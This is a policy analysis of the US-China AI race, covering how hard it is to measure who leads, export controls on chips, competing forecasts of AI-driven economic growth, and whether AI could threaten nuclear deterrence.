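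Forecasts of when AGI will arrive support Kreps's argument for transparency more than her argument for speed. In 2025 she forecast full AGI in 15 to 30 years, or between about 2040 and 2055, though she expects systems with some of its properties sooner. The 2023 expert survey's date of 2047 fits her range. An earlier survey, which Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, gave an even chance that AI would surpass people at all job tasks by 2060. If Brundage's forecast of the end of 2027 is closer, the ambiguous period is nearly over, and going faster would shorten it very little. If Kreps is right, governments have more than a decade to make their programmes easier to observe, and they could do so without speeding up development.

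Her hope that AGI would make crises easier to manage is more speculative. AGI could help only after the period she considers most dangerous. In the same volume, Fearon doubts that any AI could predict whether a particular war will happen, because that depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe. AI might still help leaders think through their options, but each government would have to trust forecasts that its rival could have reason to manipulate.

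### How leaders misjudge what they cannot measure

Formal models give A a value for q, but a real government has no reliable way to calculate one. Friedman (2019) observes in *War and Chance* that the most important judgements in international politics also tend to be the most subjective. His examples of error include underestimating the risk of terrorism before 2001 and overestimating the chance that Iraq was pursuing weapons of mass destruction in 2003. Experts also failed to anticipate the 2008 financial crisis and the Arab Spring.

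One response to uncertainty is to assume the worst. If A's officials put the chance of a dangerous shift at 10 per cent but plan as though it were certain, they will recommend a war that their own estimate does not justify. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped drive the American project in the Second World War, and Albert Einstein later said he would not have helped if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Brundage expects AI to encourage the same habit because it has both civilian and military uses, so almost any advance could have a threatening purpose.

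Officials may not even agree on what the worst case is. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders within one government can have different ideas of what is uncertain. A's decision may therefore depend on whose view prevails within its government.

Overconfidence can make an early attack more or less likely, depending on what leaders overrate. Leaders who overrate their armed forces find war more attractive. In the example, if A wrongly believed that its chance of winning was 60 per cent today and would fall to 30 per cent, it would attack once q exceeded about 19 per cent instead of 22. But leaders who overrate their own AI industry see less reason to attack, because they expect the shift in power to favour them.

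Governments may also dismiss a threat that they have never seen. One of Delaney's readers expects most of them to doubt that AI could give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, but that doubt could end abruptly. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the US government knew about the Soviet satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority in the American one. He reversed that priority after the launch, and the United States had a satellite in orbit within four months. An equally dramatic demonstration of AI could raise a government's estimate of q from almost zero to well above 22 per cent in a few days, before its experts had worked out what the new system could do.

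## Can rivals tell who is ahead in AI?

Washington learned from an accurate count of Soviet missiles in 1961 that it was well ahead. Nobody can make such a count for AI. Estimates from 2026 of how far Chinese AI trails American AI range from about two months to about eight, and the lowest and highest estimates are for the same model.

### Chips, people and data

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which a company sets by training the model on large amounts of data with thousands of specialised chips. Satellites can photograph the building that houses the chips but can't show what the model can do, and even the company's own government may know little about the model's abilities. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting" and that current assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

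Chips are the easiest part of a country's AI capacity to count. Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the supply of advanced chips and memory is the main limit on computing power, and that China is far behind in both. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips but cannot make up for the chips it lacks.

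A count of the chips inside China would also miss those that Chinese companies use elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, calls it an open secret that data centres across Asia rent computing power to Chinese firms. Washington has since tightened its rules on such rentals, and Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it cannot get enough advanced chips. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is trying to replace foreign chips with Huawei's.

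Even an exact count of a rival's computing power would be a poor guide to its AI capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model with less than a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out about half a year later and scored almost as well on Epoch's index of general capability, with 148 points to GPT-5's 150. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, scored 147, though Epoch estimates that it took more than 80 times as much computing power as Kimi K2.5. Epoch describes its computing estimates for the two American models as speculative and gives none for newer ones such as GPT-5.5.

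Counts of researchers have similar limits. A tally of Chinese-born or Chinese-trained specialists might overstate China's strength, because many work abroad. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to research cited by Qian. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had only a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, yet it had already built models that alarmed Washington.

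Data is even harder to compare. Developers in both countries do their initial training largely on the same public, mostly Western internet, which rivals can see. But more and more of their progress comes from post-training, a later stage that uses specialised data and practice tasks. Rivals can't see the practice tasks that a company has built or bought. Qian cites one estimate that puts post-training at 5 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and 55 per cent by late 2026.

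### Why test scores mislead

Analysts rely mostly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. These soon become too easy, and as scores approach the maximum, a benchmark can no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one. On a test of furniture assembly described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, for example, AI scores rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months.

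The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on problems from a mathematics contest. But on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent.

To combine such results, CAISI borrows a formula from the statistics of school examinations. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

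p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are at least 12 times those of DeepSeek's model. GPT-5.5 would therefore have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, and about a 99 per cent chance if DeepSeek's model would solve it 90 per cent of the time. The same difference in ability can look like a gap of 43 percentage points on a hard test and 9 on an easy one.

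The smallest estimates of the gap between Chinese and American AI should be read with care. In October 2026 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the best Chinese model was only 3 per cent behind its American rivals on LiveBench, a general benchmark, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gave the scores as 81.1 and 83.4. The analyst cautioned that such rankings shift, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, also put the gap at about 3 per cent, "the lowest on record". By late November, Tom's Hardware was reporting scores of 47 for the best Chinese model and 65 for the best American one on an index run by the firm Artificial Analysis. The firm had recently changed the index's method and added tests on which Chinese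 models did worse.

Developers can also choose the tests that make their models look best. CAISI found that, on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set of benchmarks, which it had fixed in advance and which included private tests, V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, while the best American models are closed. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. But testers who use private benchmarks often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse than they should.

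The testers may have interests too. CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two rivals, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests it may have a political agenda. CAISI's results show the American lead widening, whereas Artificial Analysis's results showed it holding fairly steady.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tries to avoid the ceiling on test scores by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In May 2026 METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. If two rivals both had models with time horizons above 16 hours, the measure could not reliably show which was ahead.

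### Estimates of the gap

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, whatever their country of origin, lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. This figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these calculations. If the open model's best estimate must be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months.

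Estimates for a single skill are more precise but are a weaker guide to overall strength. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI estimates that leading open models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025. The institute warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. It also does not know whether open models will match the unusually large gains that two closed American models made in April 2026.

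| Models compared | Lag behind the frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, general capability, since 2023 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models, general capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter test) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields, April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | 2 months | CAISI |
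| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Most careful estimates put America's lead over China at four to eight months, but one new model can change what governments believe. American policymakers had taken comfort in a supposed lead of six to twelve months. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of designing web pages and other software interfaces. The next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

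A week later, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported hacking results that pointed the other way. Given 41 known software flaws to exploit, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. These were preliminary results from a few tests, but they do not fit the idea that the lead had vanished. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) noted that Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth place in the Artificial Analysis ranking by September.

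A leader who had to decide in the week after Kimi K3's release whether to act against a rival would have had much worse evidence than one who waited until September.

### Models that outsiders never see

These comparisons mostly cover released models. Epoch AI warns that the leading American developers do not always release their most capable systems, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. For example, it lists an AI mathematician from Google DeepMind as unreleased and has no score for it.

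Suppose a public comparison shows American models seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies use their best models internally for six months before release, and Chinese companies release theirs at once, the real lead is 13 months. If instead Chinese companies hold theirs back for six months and American companies release at once, the real lead is one month. A government with spies inside the laboratories might know which is true, but its rival could not be sure what that government knew.

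The two governments also have different access to each other's models. Washington can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it thoroughly. For the Kimi K3 comparison, UK AISI and CAISI also tested American models without the safeguards that the public versions have. Beijing presumably cannot do this, so it may underestimate what American models can do, or assume the worst about what it cannot test.

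### What a lead of seven months is worth

If progress is steady, a follower seven months behind will have today's best American capabilities in seven months, but the leader will have advanced by the same amount. Epoch AI reports that its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-month gap is about 8 points. That is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is very unlikely to be enough to let one state disarm a nuclear power.

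The lead could become much more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose that a country's progress triples in speed once its models reach a certain level, and that the leader gets there seven months before the follower. In those seven months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 21. When the follower reaches the same level, it is about 24 points behind instead of 8. That gap is as large as the one between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out more than two years apart. An analyst who measured the lead in months would miss this change, because the follower would still be seven months behind.

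Some evidence suggests that this feedback has begun. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have said their models are speeding up their research. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. It put the share at 26 per cent in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though its own models made the ratings. Rendall and colleagues think the role of AI coding agents may be an early stage of an "intelligence explosion". They also cite the 2023 survey in which more than half of the experts gave at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

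So far, however, the faster research has not clearly produced faster progress. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Epoch AI describes the rise in its index since September 2024 as linear, whereas strong feedback should make it accelerate. Automation may be offsetting a growing difficulty in finding improvements, in which case the rise could stay linear for years. It could also accelerate later, once AI can do the parts of research that still depend on people.

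The pace of AI development has changed suddenly before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that scores on Epoch's capabilities index began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around when companies began to build models that reason through a problem before answering. The cause appears to have been a new way of training models, not AI taking over research. Even so, a government that extrapolated from earlier trends would have badly underestimated the progress that followed.

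### How a lead leaks away

A developer that is behind can catch up partly through distillation, which means collecting large numbers of answers from a stronger model and training its own model to imitate them. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this to American models in "aggressive, malicious" ways. Several leading Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation. American companies have strengthened their defences, partly by hiding the reasoning their models produce before an answer. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese developers' lag behind American ones could grow to nine months if distillation becomes harder, but does not say who made that estimate.

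Distillation copies only what a model's users can see. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that this helps explain why Kimi K3 did well at ordinary programming but badly at hacking. The public versions of American models have safeguards against misuse, so they may offer less hacking skill to copy. Rivals also cannot directly distil a model that a company keeps to itself. An American company could protect its lead by releasing less, but Beijing would then have even less idea of how large the lead was.

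Theft of the weights would be more serious, because a thief with a complete copy would have the leader's model at once, even if the leader had never released it, and the leader might not know that it had lost its lead. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model widely.

### Is China racing to AGI?

A state cannot tell what a rival is aiming for just from how far behind the rival is. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet racing to superintelligence. The behaviour of Chinese companies gives that view some support, because it looks more like competition in a crowded commercial market than a secret national project. Many publish their best models for anyone to use, including American rivals. They compete mainly on price, in a home market with more than 1,100 large language models. An analyst cited by The Business Times thinks the industry could remain unprofitable until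 2030.

A Chinese company's decision to publish its models is weak evidence about the government's intentions. A company that is behind may publish its models to win users and then stop once it takes the lead, and a secret state programme would not appear in the market. Chinese officials have warned that AI threatens security and governance, according to The Korea Times, but a government that fears a technology may still want to have it first.

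Outsiders may also read too much into official plans. Qian argues that many Americans mistake the ambitions in Chinese policy documents for achievements and treat individual successes as typical of the whole country. She thinks the belief that China is about to win persists more from fear of what the benchmarks might miss than from the benchmark results.

That fear affects how large a lead Washington thinks it needs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Better measurements of the lead would not reassure American officials if they regard every lead as too small.

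Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, VOA reports. He sees this as an obstacle to cooperation. It may also make China more patient, since a state that expects to catch up has less to gain from attacking now. China would have less reason to wait if its leaders came to believe that American AI was improving itself faster than they could match.

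## How much economic power could an AI lead bring, and how soon?

A country with the best AI models gains little power from them until they change what it can produce. Forecasts range from an extra 0.1 percentage points of economic growth a year to growth ten times as fast as today's. A government could live with a rival's AI lead for decades if the low forecasts are right, but if the high ones are right, the rival's economy could pull far ahead of its own in a few years.

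### From automation to explosive growth

AI raises output when it does a job more cheaply than a person. It raises output further if it speeds up research, because everyone can use a better design for a battery or a motor. The most dramatic forecasts also depend on reinvestment. A country could build chips and robots that do the same work as people, then spend what those produce on more chips and robots, whereas it can't use this year's income to add adult workers next year.

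Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30 per cent in a year. In one of their models, technology does not improve, and investment adds AI workers at about $15,000 each. That price comes from the cost of computing and an estimate of how much computing a human brain does, so it assumes software as efficient as the brain. At that price, an economy that reinvested a fifth of its output, much as Western countries have done in the past, would grow explosively. If each AI worker cost $75,000, the economy would have to reinvest more than 60 per cent.

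In another of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, research improves technology. Output is Y = A × K^β, where A is the level of technology and K is capital, including AI workers. Ideas get harder to find as A rises, but growing output funds more research. Using American productivity data, they find that growth keeps accelerating if β is above 0.68, that is, if doubling K alone would raise output by at least 60 per cent.

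Tasks that AI can't do would limit this growth. Suppose half the work in an economy becomes free and instant, while the other half takes people as long as before. If every product needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, output can at most double, however good the AI becomes. Economists call this a Baumol effect. Regulation could also hold growth down, but Erdil and Besiroglu think this would generally require lasting coordination between countries, which rivals afraid of falling behind would find hard to sustain.

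### The range of forecasts

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, gives one of the lowest estimates. Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over within ten years, about 4.6 per cent, by an average cost saving of about 14 per cent. The result is a productivity gain of at most 0.66 per cent over the decade. Extra investment brings the rise in output to about 1 per cent.

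In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask what would happen in the ten years after AI matches human researchers. In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer enlarge their training runs and AI does not accelerate its own development. Total AI research effort still grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. They calculate that research effort would need to grow about 600-fold to fit a century of progress into those ten years, even allowing for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work.

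Physical experiments are a weak point in this argument, since adding researchers does not shorten a drug trial. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments and replace some with simulations, and they leave a wide margin for delays. But they also consider a model in which extra researchers soon run out of work that they can do in parallel. In that model, the same ten-millionfold increase makes progress only about 13 times as fast as now, even if ideas do not get harder to find. They concede that this would leave the case for a century of progress in a decade unclear.

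Erdil and Besiroglu also report an estimate by the researcher Tom Davidson from 2021, which falls between the extremes.

| Forecast by | What it predicts | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 1 per cent more output after ten years | AI takes over few tasks and does not transform research within the decade |
| Davidson | A 30 per cent chance of explosive growth this century | Developers build sufficiently advanced AI |
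| Erdil and Besiroglu | About even odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 | AI can replace human labour across most tasks |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Probably a century of technological progress in under ten years | AI matches human researchers and companies keep scaling it up |

Much of the disagreement is about how capable AI will become. Acemoglu could be right about AI that helps with some tasks, and Erdil and Besiroglu could be right about AI that can do nearly all of them. These forecasts also don't show how the gains would be divided between countries, which matters more than their total size to a government that fears a rival.

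### What faster growth would do to the balance of power

If economies A and B start at the same size, and A grows at 3 per cent a year while B grows at 10 per cent, B will be about 1.9 times as large as A after ten years. Over that time A grows by a factor of 1.03^10, or 1.34, and B by 1.10^10, or 2.59. If B grew at 30 per cent a year, it would be twice A's size after three years and ten times its size after ten.

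Suppose, very roughly, that A's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two countries' combined output. In the earlier worked example, with the cost of war at 1, A fights if that chance is about to drop by more than 6.7 percentage points in a year. If B grows at 10 per cent a year, A's chance falls by 1.6 points in the first year and by about 16 over the decade. B would have to grow at about 35 per cent a year to cross the threshold. Growth alone would therefore give A a reason to attack only if it were explosive, which fits Monteiro and Debs's view that large and rapid economic shifts are very rare. Turning output into weapons also takes time. However, a government that expected B to invent a decisive weapon would not base its decision on the size of the two economies.

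The gap would also stay small if A could follow B. If both economies' annual growth rises from 3 to 10 per cent, but A's rises seven months later, B's economy ends up about 4 per cent larger and the gap stops growing. Even if growth rises to 30 per cent, the gap would be only about 15 per cent. A seven-month lead gives B great economic power only if A cannot match B's growth afterwards, perhaps because A's firms are slow to use AI or because B denies A the chips it needs.

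### Slow diffusion and the case for speed

Electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that such technologies shift power slowly, as ordinary firms across an economy learn to use them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States spread machine tools and mechanised production more widely and became the leading economy. Ding gives much of the credit to America's broad supply of engineers rather than to its best scientists.

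Ding has since described the AI competition as a sprint to build advanced AI followed by a marathon to put it to use. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also counts the damage from accidents, such as AI agents that wipe a company's code or leak its data. If AI adds 4 points to one country's growth but accidents take away 2, that country falls behind another that gains 3 points and loses half a point. A government that believed this would see less reason to attack a rival for building advanced AI first.

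AI may spread faster than electricity did. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings around electric motors, whereas a firm can start using a new model over the internet the day it is released. A capable enough AI could also do some of the reorganising, which would make a country less dependent on the trained workforce that Ding emphasises. The sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change how anyone works.

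Data from 2026 show that companies are spending rapidly on AI, but not yet how quickly it raises output. In a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, cited by Jackson, almost a quarter used AI agents at least moderately, and only one in five had mature arrangements for governing them. Both shares are probably lower across all companies, including those that don't use AI. The Chinese company Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose by 53 per cent in the year to the third quarter, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. That revenue measures how much Alibaba's customers spend on AI rather than how much more they produce as a result.

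### Export controls and economic windows

The United States has little influence over how quickly Chinese firms learn to use AI, but it can restrict their supply of chips. If these controls succeed, they could turn a lag of a few months into a lasting difference in growth rates. They work only until China can make comparable chips itself, so the United States has a reason to use them early, and China has a reason to act before a shortage weakens it.

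A rule from the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) sharply tightened US controls when it took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule is meant to stop China from using chips rented in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that these chips could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

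Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H200 chips provide. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. The rule also adds licence requirements for certain advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

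Nvidia has also stopped selling the H200 to China, although Washington had allowed some sales under licence. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add three more restrictions to the annual defence bill. These would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, tighten limits on chipmaking equipment, and require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

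A target of such controls can hurry, find substitutes or retaliate. Tencent's president said that the November rule left everyone in China with less advanced computing power and would probably delay his company's next models. Before the rule, Alibaba had raised its capital spending by 60 per cent in the third quarter and, in September, announced a chip that its chief executive called the most powerful in China. These steps show that China's largest firms were already investing heavily in alternatives.

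China can also impose an embargo of its own. In December 2024 it responded to American chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. It suspended the ban a year later under a trade truce. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and that its export controls helped force Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war.

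Beijing called the latest American controls "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*, but in late November it extended the suspension instead of retaliating. The extension aligns it with a pause on further controls on rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, which ends on 10 January 2027. One Chinese scholar called the option to retaliate later a "re-escalation switch". At a summit in Shenzhen that month, both governments promised to work towards a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

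China's power to retaliate may shrink too. From 1 January 2027, American law bars the Pentagon from buying Chinese rare-earth magnets, though defence contractors are lobbying for a delay, according to RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026). If American buyers find other suppliers, a Chinese embargo will hurt them less each year. Both governments may therefore expect to lose a means of pressure, which would give them a reason to use it while it still works.

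### When dependence stops restraining a state

Trade is thought to discourage war because both sides would lose it by fighting. But a state that depends on a rival for essential goods may also want to seize them or break the rival's hold over it. According to Dale Copeland's trade-expectations theory (1996), dependence restrains a state only while it expects trade to last. Once it expects the supply to end, the same dependence pushes it towards conflict. The best-known example is Japan's decision to go to war in 1941, after the United States had cut off its oil.

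Suppose peaceful trade with B is worth 5 to A each year, but A would lose 10 if B cut it off after A had come to rely on it. On average, trade benefits A only if the chance that it will continue is more than two in three. A's trade figures might look healthy until its leaders thought the chance had fallen below that level.

Chip sales to China fit this pattern. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that President Trump has called selling less advanced chips "a good thing". Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from such sales to the region in the three months to October, but it has told investors to expect no revenue from China. In Copeland's theory, that expectation matters more than the $2.4 billion, and a truce that comes up for renewal every few months will do little to improve it.

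China depends less on the newest chips than Japan did on imported oil. Japan's navy could not have kept fighting without that oil, whereas the chips China already has will keep working for years, and most of its economy does not need the newest ones. A shortage of new chips would hurt China most if its leaders believed AI was about to determine who held power.

### Taiwan's chip factories

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that Nvidia designs. Some writers call Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield", the title of a 2001 book by the journalist Craig Addison. A Chinese invasion would stop production that China's own manufacturers need and threaten supplies that the United States might fight to protect. China also could not simply capture the factories and run them, because they depend on foreign machines, materials and maintenance.

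Export controls weaken the protection Taiwan gets from making chips that China needs. If Chinese companies can't buy TSMC's best chips, China would lose less if an attack stopped the factories, while American AI companies would still lose their main supplier. A Chinese government that feared falling far behind in AI might then see an attack as a way to slow the United States, even if it gained no chips. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip factories if China invaded. That threat could deter a government that wanted to capture the factories, but not one that wanted to deny them to the United States.

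Chips are only one of China's reasons for attacking Taiwan or holding back. Its claim to the island is older than the chip industry, it still buys many ordinary chips there, and a war could harm it far more than delaying American AI would help it. China's incentives may also change as TSMC opens factories in Arizona, which could make the United States less dependent on Taiwan. That prospect would give China a reason to attack soon if it wanted to cut off American chips, but a reason to wait if it wanted to take the island, since Washington might become less willing to fight for it.

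## Could an AI lead overturn the military balance between nuclear powers?

The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they cannot safely invade it or make it give up its nuclear weapons. Even if AI made state B's economy many times larger than state A's, B could not use that wealth to conquer A as long as A could still destroy some of B's cities. A decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power therefore depends largely on removing its ability to retaliate. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable every rival's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

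### How nuclear deterrence works

Nuclear deterrence rests on a secure second strike, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. States protect this ability by hiding their weapons and keeping more than one kind. The United States has missiles in hardened silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China also move missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. A state needs only enough surviving weapons to cause damage that the attacker would find unacceptable, even if its arsenal is smaller than the attacker's. Nobody can say in advance exactly how much damage that would take.

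Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explains that nuclear weapons change the balance of power because a nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. He compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depended on strength and skill. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side may bid higher if it cares more about what is at stake. The stronger state can still put pressure on the weaker one over minor interests, but the weaker one has a credible answer to threats against its survival.

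### How AI might disarm a nuclear power

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in what strategists call a "splendid first strike", disable the networks that carry the rival's launch orders, or shoot down whatever the rival fired back.

AI could help with all three. Her co-author Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described how machine learning might find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar. The United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, so AI might also greatly reduce the area US forces would have to search and bombard to destroy mobile launchers. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum,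 2025) adds that autonomous weapons could attack command posts or the nuclear weapons themselves unusually quickly.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues in more detail that such an attack could become practical. In this account, deterrence has lasted because a disarming strike costs too much, not because it is physically impossible. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. B could then afford a large fleet of radar satellites to detect submarines' wakes and track mobile launchers. Satellites with lasers could find even stationary submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones could follow them. Missiles fired from B's own submarines on low trajectories could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, so A would have little time to launch its missiles before they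 landed. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down the missiles that survived the strike and were launched.

The tenfold saving is hard to justify from the accounts Pimpale uses. At two American rocket companies, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of between two and three. A tenfold fall would also require large savings in production. Pimpale replies that production includes a lot of engineering work, and that a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Large savings may be possible on specialised components made in small numbers, but AI would save less on welding, assembly and launches.

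B would also need to prevent A from making the same savings. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI could give B a decisive advantage over a rival with today's systems, but not over one only slightly behind. B might therefore need a large lead, which A could shorten by stealing B's model. Epoch AI estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by seven months on average, which leaves little time to deploy large numbers of interceptors before the rival's costs fall too.

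### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose state A has 300 nuclear warheads. State B's first strike destroys 90 per cent of them, and its missile defences stop 90 per cent of the remaining 30. B has stopped 99 per cent of A's arsenal, but three warheads still reach B's cities. If each of the 300 warheads independently has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that none does is only about 5 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of escaping unharmed, B would need a more than 99.96 per cent chance of stopping each warhead.

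In practice, many warheads travel together, so they survive or are destroyed together. Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry as many as 200. If A has five submarines at sea and B has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, at least one will escape about one time in four.

### Why the deterrent may hold

Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to give state B confidence in a disarming strike. If we imagine that AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, he says, we can invent endless threats and have no way to plan for them. But any AI would lack some information. If a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, for example, AI cannot know the result before the order goes out. State A can use the same method to move its launchers unpredictably.

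A can also build decoys. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, the RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that decoys and other deceptions can make nuclear weapons as hard to find as the defender likes, and that combining all the sensor data may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy would not go that far, but thinks the problem is extremely difficult. Geist also expects AI to improve deception by acting as a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

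If A feared that B's AI could break into its command system, it could separate that system more strictly from outside networks (air-gapping). Some orders would still have to travel by radio, but A could encrypt them with random codes printed on paper and given to its forces beforehand. A could even program missiles before launch so that they needed no further instructions, though Fearon considers this dangerous.

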